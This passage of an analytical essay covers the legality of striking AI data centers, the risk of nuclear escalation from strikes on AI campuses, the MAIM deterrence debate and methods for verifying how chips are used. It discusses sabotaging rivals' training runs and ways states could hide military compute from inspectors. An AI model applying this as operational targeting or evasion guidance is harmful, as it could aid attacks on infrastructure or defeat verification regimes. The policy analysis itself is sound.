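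That view is mostly about single buildings. Lawyers disagree about larger areas, such as a military base with civilian buildings on it, so a company's data center is not necessarily a lawful target just because it is on Army land.

Moffet and Travers, both at Queen's University Belfast, are stricter than the ICRC. They argue that a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building, so an attack on it may be indiscriminate even when the military does use the building. This appears to be a minority position. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that under the dominant view the whole building can become a target.

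### Are data an object?

The law of war protects civilian "objects", and governments haven't settled whether data count as objects. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that only 11 states had addressed the question. Seven treat data as an object, and two are undecided. The other two, Israel and Denmark, say that an object has to be visible and tangible.

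When a missile destroys a data center, the dispute over data affects only whether lost civilian records count as civilian harm, as the majority holds. The dispute matters much more for hacking. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware aimed at the power grid that feeds two data centers, one running weapons simulations and the other storing social security records. If the malware is likely to start fires, everyone agrees that it is an attack. If it would only delete data, states with the narrower view wouldn't call it an attack, and most of the targeting rules wouldn't apply, though commanders would still have a general duty to take care to spare civilians.

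States also disagree about whether malware that disables a system without breaking or deleting anything counts as an attack. Of the 24 that have discussed what "attack" means in cyber operations, 12 take a broad view that doesn't always require physical damage, six take a narrow one and six haven't chosen. Articles of War's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) reports that the question came up again at CyCon, a yearly conference on cyber conflict, and calls it stubbornly resistant to resolution.

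If hackers erased the weights of a company's unfinished model during a war but left its chips intact, Israel and Denmark might not count this as damage to an object, because weights are data. Under the broader view, which treats data as an object, the weights of a civilian chatbot would be a protected civilian object, and the weights of a targeting model would be a military objective. The law is therefore least settled for the covert steps on the MAIM ladder.

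### The defender's duty to separate

The side that mixes its military and civilian computing must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Under the Protocol, this includes keeping military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as it can.

Just Security suggests three ways an army can reduce the risk to civilians when it uses data centers. It can stay out of centers that serve civilians. If it needs a commercial provider, it can put its work in a separate building or in a portable data center like those Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it can't avoid sharing, it can at least avoid centers that hold health or banking data. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents in a dedicated military center, so when North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

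How far states must separate military from civilian computing depends on what is "feasible", and armies can interpret that word in their own favor. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it capabilities that it couldn't get from state data centers alone. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty includes strict physical separation. Moffet and Travers think it does, and compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area. The Pentagon's cloud rules, which let unclassified military work share a building with civilian customers, would probably fail their test.

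Under the Protocol, an attacker must meet its obligations to civilians even if the defender has broken the rules.

### The Gulf and other attacks

Lawyers have reached different conclusions about Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers. Just Security says that a definitive judgment requires knowing what the sites were doing, and that the strikes were illegal unless the sites were doing military work or were almost certain to do it later. It also rejects the explanation in Iranian state media that Iran struck the centers to "identify the role" they played, because an attacker has to establish their role before striking.

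Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. They see no sign of military work at the sites and think an attack might have been indiscriminate even if there had been some. SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, says data centers should not be considered lawful targets, but it urges governments and companies to keep military work separate from civilian work so that the centers don't become lawful targets. Iran told Human Rights Watch that its operations were aimed at American military bases and facilities, which is hard to reconcile with bombing Amazon data centers.

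On the public evidence, Moffet and Travers are probably right that the strikes were illegal, since Iran's explanation suggests that it hadn't checked what the sites did. Calling them war crimes would require more evidence, because prosecutors would have to show that someone acted deliberately or recklessly, and a garbled statement on state television is weak evidence of what a commander knew.

American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, and SMEX cites reports linking one of them to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. If the Guards were running operations from it, the attack on it would be much easier to defend legally, but Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge.

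Russia's and Ukraine's tit-for-tat explanations are legally weak. Both countries have joined the Protocol, which bans reprisals against civilian objects, so neither can justify hitting a civilian data center by saying that the other did it first. Each needs evidence of military use. The Protocol also restricts attacks on military objectives near a nuclear power plant if the attacks could release radiation, so Sberbank's data center at Balakovo would be a legally risky target even if it served the army.

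### Lawful targets can still be dangerous

An early-warning radar is clearly a military objective, and Ukraine had a strong legal case for hitting the one at Armavir. In a war between nuclear powers, the same radar would be among the most dangerous things to attack. The rule of proportionality doesn't capture this danger, so a commander could follow every rule on targets and still start a nuclear crisis. Lawyers compare the military advantage with the civilian harm that the attack itself would cause, and they don't normally count what the enemy might do in response.

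Cloud companies can host an army's computing in a neutral country, and UNIDIR warns that an attack there could widen the war. A state that is attacked keeps its right of self-defense even if the target was lawful.

A government that struck a campus only to slow a rival's AI could make the strike look worse to the rival by defending it in law. It would have to argue that the campus was contributing to the rival's military action, while also trying to calm the rival by saying that the campus was purely an AI project and that the rival's armed forces were never the target. A more convincing legal argument would give the rival's generals more reason to think that the strike was aimed at them.

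## Would a strike meant to slow AI be taken for an attack on nuclear forces?

If a nuclear power bombed a rival's AI campus in calm times, and the campus did not support the rival's nuclear forces, the rival's leaders would probably understand that the attack was about AI. They would be much more likely to fear for their nuclear forces if the two countries were already in a crisis and the campus also supported missile warning. But the attack could lead to nuclear use even if they understood its purpose, because it would hit their homeland and they might think their survival depended on advanced AI.

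### The six conditions

In Acton's account, six conditions must hold for a conventional attack to cause unplanned nuclear escalation. The table applies them to a missile strike on a campus that trains frontier models.

| Condition | Strike on an American campus | Strike on a Chinese campus |
|---|---|---|
| The target serves a strategic function | No public evidence | No public evidence, but China publishes far less |
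| Its loss degrades warning, decision or retaliation | Not for months or years | Not for months or years |
| The victim notices | At once | At once |
| The victim cannot tell that the aim is limited | Most likely if the weapon is a long-range ballistic missile | Most likely in a war where American forces are already hitting missile launchers |
| The attacker misjudges the effect | Plausible | Plausible, since military use is harder to see from outside |
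| Alerting nuclear forces seems to help | A little | Considerably |

Among American strategic functions, NORAD's air defense software comes closest to sharing a site with AI training. It runs in Amazon's cloud, but probably not beside a training cluster.

A country that loses an early-warning satellite, as in Acton's scenarios, is immediately less able to detect a nuclear attack, but losing an AI training campus would not stop it from detecting or answering one.

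Inference matters more from day to day, but it can move to wherever there are enough spare chips. The loss would be serious only if the attacker destroyed most of the places that could run the military's copies of the models.

The victim would notice a missile strike immediately, but sabotage of a training run could go unnoticed for months and would cause no alarm until someone found it. The danger is that investigators find it during a crisis and can't tell how far it has spread.

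Whether the victim can tell that a strike has a limited aim depends partly on the weapon. Delaney notes that China's longest-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, don't seem to let it launch a strike that American officers would know was non-nuclear. If China fired one with a conventional warhead at a campus in Tennessee, the officers would see a missile built for nuclear weapons and might not know for up to half an hour whether it carried one. Moving military work off the campus would not remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the missile. Delaney thinks this might make China especially reluctant to attempt such a strike. The United States has less of a problem because its ships, submarines and bombers can fire conventional cruise missiles at targets in China, although some of those bombers can also carry nuclear weapons.

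The answer also depends on what else is happening between the two countries. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its armed forces and economy. An attacker that wanted only to delay a model would then have trouble convincing anyone of that. Mueller also warns that a traceable attack on a rival's military AI could suggest that the attacker is preparing for war.

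Attackers know their own motives and may assume that the victim can see them too. According to Zhao and Li, Chinese leaders would probably make this mistake if they attacked the American missile defenses in South Korea. American planners could make the same mistake if they attacked a Chinese AI campus, especially if they didn't know that a PLA unit was renting part of it.

China also has more to gain than the United States from putting its nuclear forces on alert. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that are hard to find, so putting its bombers on alert would mostly send a signal. China has fewer warheads and relies more on mobile missiles, which are safer once they leave their bases. If Chinese leaders saw even a small chance of a wider attack, they would have good reason to disperse those missiles, and American satellites would probably detect the movement.

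### How a victim's suspicion changes

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that in calm times the victim's leaders think there is a 95 percent chance that a strike is meant only to slow AI and a 5 percent chance that it is the start of an attack on their strategic forces.

In a hypothetical case, missiles hit several AI sites. An attacker that wanted only to slow AI would choose these sites 80 percent of the time. An attacker going after the strategic forces would have little reason to hit them if they were purely civilian, and would do so 10 percent of the time. If the sites also served missile warning, that attacker would hit them 90 percent of the time.

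Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in calm times. In 950 of them the attacker cares only about AI, and 760 of those hit these sites. The other 50 open an attack on strategic forces, and 5 of those hit these sites if the sites are civilian, or 45 if they are shared. An attack on these sites is therefore the start of an attack on strategic forces in 5 of 765 cases (0.65 percent) if the sites are civilian, and in 45 of 805 cases (5.6 percent) if they are shared.

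In a crisis, the leaders might start by thinking there was a 30 percent chance of an attack on their strategic forces. The same arithmetic gives much higher figures:

| | Suspicion before the strike | After a strike on civilian sites | After a strike on shared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 5% | 0.65% | 5.6% |
| Crisis | 30% | 5% | 33% |

A strike on purely civilian sites should make the leaders less suspicious, because an enemy about to start a nuclear war has better uses for its missiles. A strike on shared sites gives them almost no evidence either way, so they stay about as suspicious as before. In this example, sharing is dangerous because it removes evidence that would have calmed them.

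Sharing sites raises the odds leaders assign to an attack on strategic forces ninefold, and a crisis raises them about eightfold, so together they raise the odds about 73-fold. The odds are 1 to 152 in calm times with civilian sites, and about 1 to 2 in a crisis with shared sites. With only one of the two factors present, leaders would put the probability of such an attack at around 5 percent.

The result depends on what the leaders believe about the sites, which may be wrong. In a crisis, if they think there is an even chance that the sites serve missile warning, their suspicion that the strike is an attack on nuclear forces is 21 percent. A government that doesn't know what its own armed forces run in a commercial data center could therefore suffer much of the harm of sharing it with missile warning, even if no warning work is done there.

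The choice of target matters even more. Suppose the attacker hits a small classified data center that does missile warning work and trains no AI models. An attacker interested only in AI would choose it perhaps 10 percent of the time. The leaders' suspicion that the strike was an attack on their nuclear forces would then be 32 percent in calm times and 79 percent in a crisis. An attacker that wants the victim to understand its purpose would have to avoid such sites, but it may not know where they are.

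Waiting can reduce suspicion if the warning system still works. Suppose an hour passes after the strike on shared sites in the crisis, and the satellites and radars detect nothing else coming. Suppose also that an enemy attacking the strategic forces would follow up within the hour 90 percent of the time, while one interested only in AI would do so 10 percent of the time. Suspicion would then fall from 33 percent back to 5 percent. If the strike had disabled the warning system, the leaders could not learn that nothing else was coming. A strike that hits a building used for warning but leaves the system working is therefore much less dangerous than one that stops the warning.

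The example leaves out the possibility that the attacker wants to weaken the victim's conventional forces, which would be a natural reading in a war over Taiwan. A 33 percent suspicion is also not the same as a 33 percent chance of nuclear war, since leaders with that level of suspicion could respond by only putting bombers on alert. Real leaders are unlikely to reason this neatly. With explosions on their own soil, they might not consider that an AI company's campus is an unlikely first target in a nuclear war.

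### An attack on the homeland

Leaders who knew that an attack was aimed only at AI might still escalate, partly because of how large the attack would have to be. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one project might require hitting fewer targets, but a rival with several leading developers could continue with the others.

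A strike small enough to look limited may not delay a rival for long, while one large enough to delay it for years would look like the start of a war, whatever the attacker said. Delaney's list of possible attacks on American AI runs from hacking to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the country. The United States could understand such an explosion correctly and still treat it as the start of a war.

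In 2018, the first Trump administration included attacks on civilian populations and infrastructure, as well as on warning systems, in its list of non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response. A campaign against data centers and the power plants that supply them could count as an attack on civilian infrastructure even if it hit nothing connected to nuclear forces.

A threat to strike the attacker's data centers in return might also be too weak to deter an attack. A government that is losing the AI race might accept the loss of its own program in exchange for destroying its rival's stronger one. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The leading country would therefore have to threaten something worse, and carrying out that threat would take the conflict beyond AI.

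Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals strongly discourage large attacks of this sort. Below some threshold, an attack would bring little or no risk of a nuclear response, but he doubts that anyone, including the government that would have to respond, knows in advance where that threshold is. This uncertainty should make an attacker cautious, but it also means that an attacker could cross the threshold while believing it was well below it.

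Entanglement adds less danger to a large strike, which is already close to war, than to a small one. A single strike on a remote campus might be seen as a limited act if the campus was civilian, but probably not if the victim's warning officers were using it.

### AI as a strategic asset in itself

Learning that a strike was only about AI would not reassure a government that believed superintelligence would decide which country dominated the world, although the worked example assumes it would be reassuring. The government's leaders would see the strike as an attempt to cripple their country for good, particularly if the attacker kept developing its own AI. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own development.

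Some of the people who look after nuclear weapons do think about AI in these terms. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by three people at Los Alamos, argues that AI could help an adversary find ways to defeat the American deterrent faster than the United States could change it. The Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The paper says the country should be ready to field a wide variety of weapons so that no single discovery could disarm it. It predicts that AI will help find those weapons, and acknowledges that this approach could start an arms race.

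On this view, a country that lost its leading AI campuses could lose its ability to protect its nuclear forces. A training campus would then have a strategic function even if no warning officer had ever used it.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks such fears are exaggerated. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test. The other side could use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. If Fearon is right, a country could lose the AI race badly and still deter an invasion.

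I find the technical part of his argument more convincing than the idea that governments will act on it. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right, and neither companies raising money to build AI nor officials asking for budgets have much reason to play down its abilities. Mazarr thinks the danger is smaller because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so no government will face a single moment of sudden defeat. He adds that Chinese experts mostly don't seem to expect such a moment.

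Even a government that did expect one would not face the time pressure of Acton's scenarios, because it would have months or years to act. The obvious response would be to attack the other side's AI before it pulled too far ahead. This could lead to a series of strikes on data centers, with each government convinced that it was acting in self-defense. The later strikes would take place during a crisis, when a strike on any target looks more suspicious.

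### MAIM's defenders and critics

The theory of MAIM assumes that a government can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI, and carry out the threat if necessary, without starting a major war. Much of the debate about the theory therefore concerns how the rival would react.

In March 2025 Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman published an early critique, which Mazarr has since restated. They doubted that a government could know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A developer that had already reached superintelligence might also be able to stop an attack. They feared that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

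Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found that it lacks several features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They also argued that the threat of retaliation could deter sabotage, because Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than risk a nuclear war by attacking an American data center.

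Others have made similar objections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the theory assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* checks the proposal against the usual requirements for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat, and concludes that it doesn't yet meet them all.

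Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to several of the critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They argued mainly that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, they say, would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Governments should be less likely to panic if they discuss in advance what they would sabotage and let each other inspect some of their data centers.

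They also answer the point about red lines by suggesting one, the moment when AI systems begin to do AI research with no human involvement. Most projections they know of put months or years between that moment and superintelligence. They add that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has been willing to test that threshold.

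That example also supports the critics. If a vague nuclear threat deters attacks on American infrastructure, it should also deter many attacks on the power plants that feed American data centers, and MAIM depends on China being able to threaten those plants. Wildeford and Delaney made almost the same argument using the 2018 American nuclear policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that their critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project before it became dangerous, much as the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so this precedent is weak evidence of what would happen if China or the United States were attacked.

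Delaney later tried to estimate how likely the theory is to hold. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that events would follow the theory. His figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which could range from rebuilding the data centers to going to war. These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

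He also comes closest to the entanglement argument, noting that AI infrastructure is tied so closely to economic and military power that a victim might find an attack more escalatory than the attacker intended. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that, if other communication fails, a state can use small acts of sabotage to tell a rival it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival understands the message. Officers who found foreign code in a data center used for both AI training and military intelligence would have to decide whether it was a warning about AI or preparation for war, and in a crisis they might assume it was preparation for war.

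The RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He would back this up with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience, so that neither side could gain much from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also prioritizes resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

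Resilience should reduce the risk of misreading, since a government with working copies of everything important can wait and see. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect some of the steps Mazarr lists, such as hiding and hardening AI facilities, to cause panic, because a rival that can neither see a project nor stop it may decide to attack early. Mueller acknowledges this tension between making a country's AI as safe as possible from attack and reassuring its rival by leaving it exposed.

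### Entanglement as a shield

A government might deliberately put missile-warning systems in its AI campuses to deter attackers who fear hitting something nuclear by accident. This would follow the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of threats that "leave something to chance". Nobody would believe a president who threatened nuclear war over a burned server hall. But if the hall also processed missile warnings, an attacker would risk the president misunderstanding the strike and overreacting.

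There is no public sign that any government is deliberately entangling AI compute with nuclear command systems. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions a similar tactic, in which a state could make escalation look more likely by placing assets that a rival might attack near civilian populations. The law of war forbids using civilians to shield military targets, so a government that put military computing among them for this reason would break that law. It would also ignore the "city avoidance" that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

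The idea has some merit, because this kind of shield might prevent the limited attacks that nuclear threats fail to deter. Kroenig and Massa have suggested that enemies who fear escalation may leave dual-use systems alone, and Russia's restraint towards commercial satellites may be partly due to fear of the American response.

In the worked example, sharing raises the victim's suspicion in a crisis from 5 percent to 33 percent, more than six times as high. If the risk of nuclear use rises in proportion, the shield has to prevent about 84 percent of the attacks that would otherwise happen, or the country ends up worse off. That might be possible against a cautious rival with a weak motive, but it seems much less likely against a government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would destroy it, which is the kind of attacker the campus most needs protection from.

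Hosting warning data also protects the campus only if rivals know the data is there. Governments keep the details of their warning systems secret because announcing where the data goes would give an enemy a list of targets for a conventional war. Some attackers would ignore such an announcement anyway. Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, apparently without knowing what they were used for.

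If the warning system has a working backup elsewhere, an attack on the campus does it no real harm. The victim's officers would know this and stay calm, and a rival who worked it out would have no reason to fear a nuclear response. To make the threat real, the government would have to do without the backup, so that losing the campus would leave it unable to detect an attack. That would weaken its defense against a nuclear attack in order to protect a training run.

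## Can military work be kept apart from frontier AI training, and could a rival check?

A government can keep its military work out of the buildings, networks and chips that train frontier models. It can't keep the models themselves separate from military work, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on an army's machines. With the owner's cooperation, foreign inspectors could probably detect a large secret training run on a civilian campus, but they could easily miss a few hundred chips running a model for an intelligence agency. The most promising ways to reduce the danger are therefore steps a government can take without outside verification.

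### Buildings, networks, chips and models

Separate buildings give the best protection against missiles, because a military system with its own building and power supply keeps running if a missile wrecks the training campus.

An air gap makes it hard for an intruder in a company's training cluster to reach a secret region, but it doesn't protect that region from a bomb if both sets of machines are in the same building.

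Putting customers on separate chips keeps their data apart. This kind of separation is the easiest to arrange and to undo. An army that runs nothing on a company's chips today could requisition them next week, so a promise about chips covers only their current use.

Models are different because engineers can copy them. Shavit (2023) acknowledges in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the weights of a forbidden model could be "copied undetectably" after training. The Pentagon's Claude and the PLA's DeepSeek are copies of models that companies trained for a much wider market. A government could train its own military model, but it would need a second frontier cluster, and that cluster would be a military site.

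The main risk of sharing only a model is that someone tampers with it during training. An army can reduce that risk by testing each new version and keeping the old one in service until it trusts the replacement.

### How an outsider could check a cluster

Shavit took his idea from nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to check how a country uses them. The same chips can likewise train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and an outside observer would see no difference.

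Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 interviews with specialists, developed the approach further. They divide the problem into checking the work that an owner declares and showing that the owner isn't doing any other work. For one cluster, the main steps would be:

1. **Declaration.** The owner lists its sites, its chips and the large jobs running on them.
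2. **Observation from outside.** Satellite images and electricity use show where the large data centers are and roughly how big they are.
3. **Chip records.** Inspectors compare chipmakers' sales records with the owner's list, then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips.
4. **Signed logs.** At random moments, software built into each chip saves the part of the model that is in its memory. The chip also calculates a short code, called a hash, from the saved file. The owner keeps the file but can't swap it for another one later, because a different file would produce a different hash.
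5. **Re-running samples.** The owner provides a protected record of the training run, including the data, the settings and unfinished versions of the model. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the results match what the chips logged. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original.
6. **Adding up the computing.** Power meters, or devices that tap the cables between chips, show how much work the cluster did. If the declared jobs account for only 80 percent of it, the inspectors ask about the rest.
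7. **Asking people.** Inspectors interview staff, whistleblowers come forward, and intelligence agencies keep spying.

The steps have to work together because a cheater will look for the weakest one. Baker and colleagues think every technical obstacle they found has a plausible solution. But in 2025 many of the devices had not yet been built or seriously tested, and the researchers expected a determined state to get around the technical checks until much more progress had been made. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

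Inspectors could detect a large training run by checking only a sample of chips. Shavit estimated that, in a world with ten million AI chips, they would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. Today's largest runs use more operations than that. At 1,000 checks per inspector, the work would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world probably has more than ten million such chips now, but the number of inspectors would still be manageable.

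### A campus declared "training only"

Suppose a company declares its 100,000-chip campus "training only, no defense work", and its government lets foreign inspectors in. The table gives rough judgments of what each method would find if the devices work as their designers hope.

| Method | Secret military training run on 20,000 chips | Military inference service on 300 chips | Second campus that the company hasn't declared | Finished weights copied to an army network |
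|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and outside power data | Misses | Misses | Likely to catch | Misses |
| Chip records | Misses | Misses | Likely to catch | Misses |
| Logs and random chip inspections | Likely to catch | Might catch | Misses | Misses |
| Re-running samples | Catches a run disguised as a civilian one | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Power meters on site | Likely to catch | Misses | Misses | Misses |
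| Taps on the cables between chips | Likely to catch | Might catch | Misses | Misses |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Might catch | Probably misses | Might catch | Might catch |

In the last column, the company's declaration is true because the army runs the model elsewhere. An attack on the campus would still destroy the source of the army's next model, as Cameron Stanley argued about Grok.

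The 300-chip service is the hardest to find and possibly the most important. A few hundred chips could probably handle all the text that Maven's users process on the Pentagon's top-secret network in a day. Its 300 chips would be 0.3 percent of the campus total, and power meters accurate to within 1 percent could miss 1,000. Baker and colleagues also say that a small deployment could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and they doubt that interviews would reveal it, because so few people would need to know.

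Random inspections do better. If each inspected chip has a probability q of holding evidence, the number of chips that inspectors need to check for a 90 percent chance of success is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit suggests that each chip save a snapshot about once every ten days, so after a month about 95 percent of the chips in a secret job would hold one. For the training run on 20,000 chips, the share of the campus's chips holding such a snapshot (q) is about 0.19, and checking 11 chips is enough. For the service on 300 chips, q is about 0.00285, and inspectors would have to check about 800. Doing that every month would keep around ten inspectors busy at one campus. If they instead checked once at the end of the year, and the service had run all year, about 770 checks would be enough in total.

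Finding the right chip might not help inspectors. The snapshot shows which model was in the chip's memory, but not who was using it. Developers constantly run their own models on training campuses to test them, so if the intelligence agency was using the company's latest model, the snapshot would look just like one from an ordinary test. Inspectors could tell the two apart only by reading the questions and answers, which the agency would never allow.

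Some chips might not be logged at all. Shavit says there is no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model or doing something unrelated, such as climate modeling. Until there is one, he would exempt a fraction of the chips from logging, and 300 chips could easily fit within that exemption.

"Defense work" is also hard to define in a way a machine can check. Baker and colleagues' methods test properties of models, data and code, but the same model can find flooded fields or columns of tanks in a satellite image. They suggest that a treaty could limit the use of weapons data, but note that small systems may be good enough for many narrow military jobs. A simpler rule would probably work better for this campus. The company could promise that nobody outside the campus uses its machines, and inspectors could check the building's connections.

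Inspections would work best against the most dangerous kind of sharing, where a data center used for AI training also processes missile warnings. That work would need secure lines to a command center, guards, cleared staff and backup power, and an inspector walking through the building would have a fair chance of noticing these even if one door stayed locked. An unclassified logistics program would leave few such signs, but losing it would also be less likely to frighten anyone with authority over nuclear weapons.

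### What an inspection gives away

A frontier developer's most valuable possession is its weights, and Shavit's logs consist of pieces of them. His design tries to protect the weights by giving inspectors only hashes and having the owner and inspectors do the re-running together securely. Baker and colleagues propose running tests inside small "trusted" clusters that both sides guard, so that inspectors would learn only whether the owner had passed.

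Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors that would read a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a destabilizing model. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust a program that one of them might have tampered with.

Neither government would easily trust the chips. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could secretly work with the chip's owner to switch off the logging. Chinese inspectors would have good reason to worry about this with American chips on American soil, as would American inspectors with Chinese chips. Sales records are also becoming less useful, because China is buying fewer American chips and Nvidia's records don't cover the chips Huawei makes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it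 can buy under license, as it builds its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Military secrecy is a different problem, since a government can reveal a secret by refusing an inspection. If it opened ten campuses to foreign inspectors and refused to open the eleventh, its rival would have a good idea of where the military's computers were. The government could avoid this by refusing inspections at a few civilian campuses as well, but then the rival would learn much less from the inspections it was allowed.

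Inspectors on a visit would also learn a lot about how the campus works, which might help a government planning to attack it. Shavit's proposal partly addresses this, because the owner could remove the sampled chips and send them to a neutral site.

### India's separate lists

The closest precedent is India's separation of its civilian and military nuclear programs. The two had been closely mixed, and most countries had refused to sell India reactors or fuel because it had tested nuclear weapons and wouldn't join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate the programs and open the civilian one to the IAEA in return for access to foreign nuclear trade.

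In 2006 India published a plan to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014. Safeguards are the inspections, seals, cameras and accounts that the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The other eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons.

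When India decided which of its facilities were civilian, it left out any inside a larger site of strategic importance, even if the facility itself normally did no strategic work. A similar rule for AI would probably keep the campuses that the United States is putting on Army bases off the civilian list. One plant that recovers plutonium from used fuel was under safeguards only while it processed fuel from inspected reactors. Inspectors could similarly be present at a data center while it trained a declared model and leave when the army used it, but they would then know exactly when the army was using it.

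India's plan shows that a nuclear-armed country can open part of a mixed civilian and military program to inspectors without revealing the rest. But critics argued that imported uranium would let India save its own scarce supply for bombs, and nothing in the safeguards prevented that. Similarly, a country that moved its civilian AI work into inspected campuses could free other chips for its army.

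Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage over AI inspectors. Plutonium diverted to a weapon is missing from the civilian stockpile, and inspectors may find the gap in the accounts, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

India accepted safeguards largely because it got something valuable in return. Shavit suggests that China might similarly get looser US export controls if the two governments could agree on permitted uses for restricted chips and check that China was keeping to them. In 2026 the United States has instead been tightening those controls. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

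### Why governments prefer to share

Sharing computing infrastructure with civilian users is cheaper for armed forces than keeping it separate, and it gives them newer technology sooner. Cloud companies spread the cost of buildings, engineers and spare machines over thousands of customers. A separate military cluster needs its own, and many of its chips would sit idle in peacetime. China's leaders have made sharing an official policy, and the Pentagon has spent years persuading AI companies to put their best models on its networks.

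The timing of the costs and benefits also favors sharing. A government would pay for separation every year but would benefit only in a crisis that might never happen. Part of that benefit would go to its rival, which would be less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, so budget officials would get little credit for funding separation.

Some governments may also worry that separation would make their training campuses easier to attack. A rival that knew a campus did no military work could expect a strike there to be seen as limited. But a purely civilian campus has more legal protection, and an enemy in an ordinary war has less reason to bomb it.

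The cost depends heavily on what the government separates. Moving all unclassified defense work out of commercial data centers would take years and cost billions. Keeping only missile warning and nuclear command away from frontier AI campuses would be much cheaper, because there is no public evidence that any of that work is there now. If officers wanted an AI tool that needed 300 chips, the chips would cost about $12 million at roughly $40,000 each. A second set in another building would cost another $12 million, plus the servers and buildings. By comparison, the Pentagon's new cloud contract could be worth $21.6 billion.

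### Steps that need no inspectors

A government could decide, without a treaty, that nothing supporting missile warning, nuclear planning or launch orders may run on a campus that trains frontier models or depend on its power supply. This would help even if a rival never heard about the rule or didn't believe it, because after a strike on the campus, the government's own officers would know that their warning system didn't depend on it.

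Leaders of a country under attack would need to know within minutes whether the bombed sites did warning work. In the worked example about a victim's suspicions, leaders who were unsure of this were about four times as suspicious as leaders who knew the sites were civilian. A command center could keep an up-to-date register of which important military systems run in which commercial buildings. The register would cost very little, but it would have to be secret because it would be extremely valuable to an enemy. China's high command may need one more than the Pentagon does, since individual PLA units post their own requests for computing.

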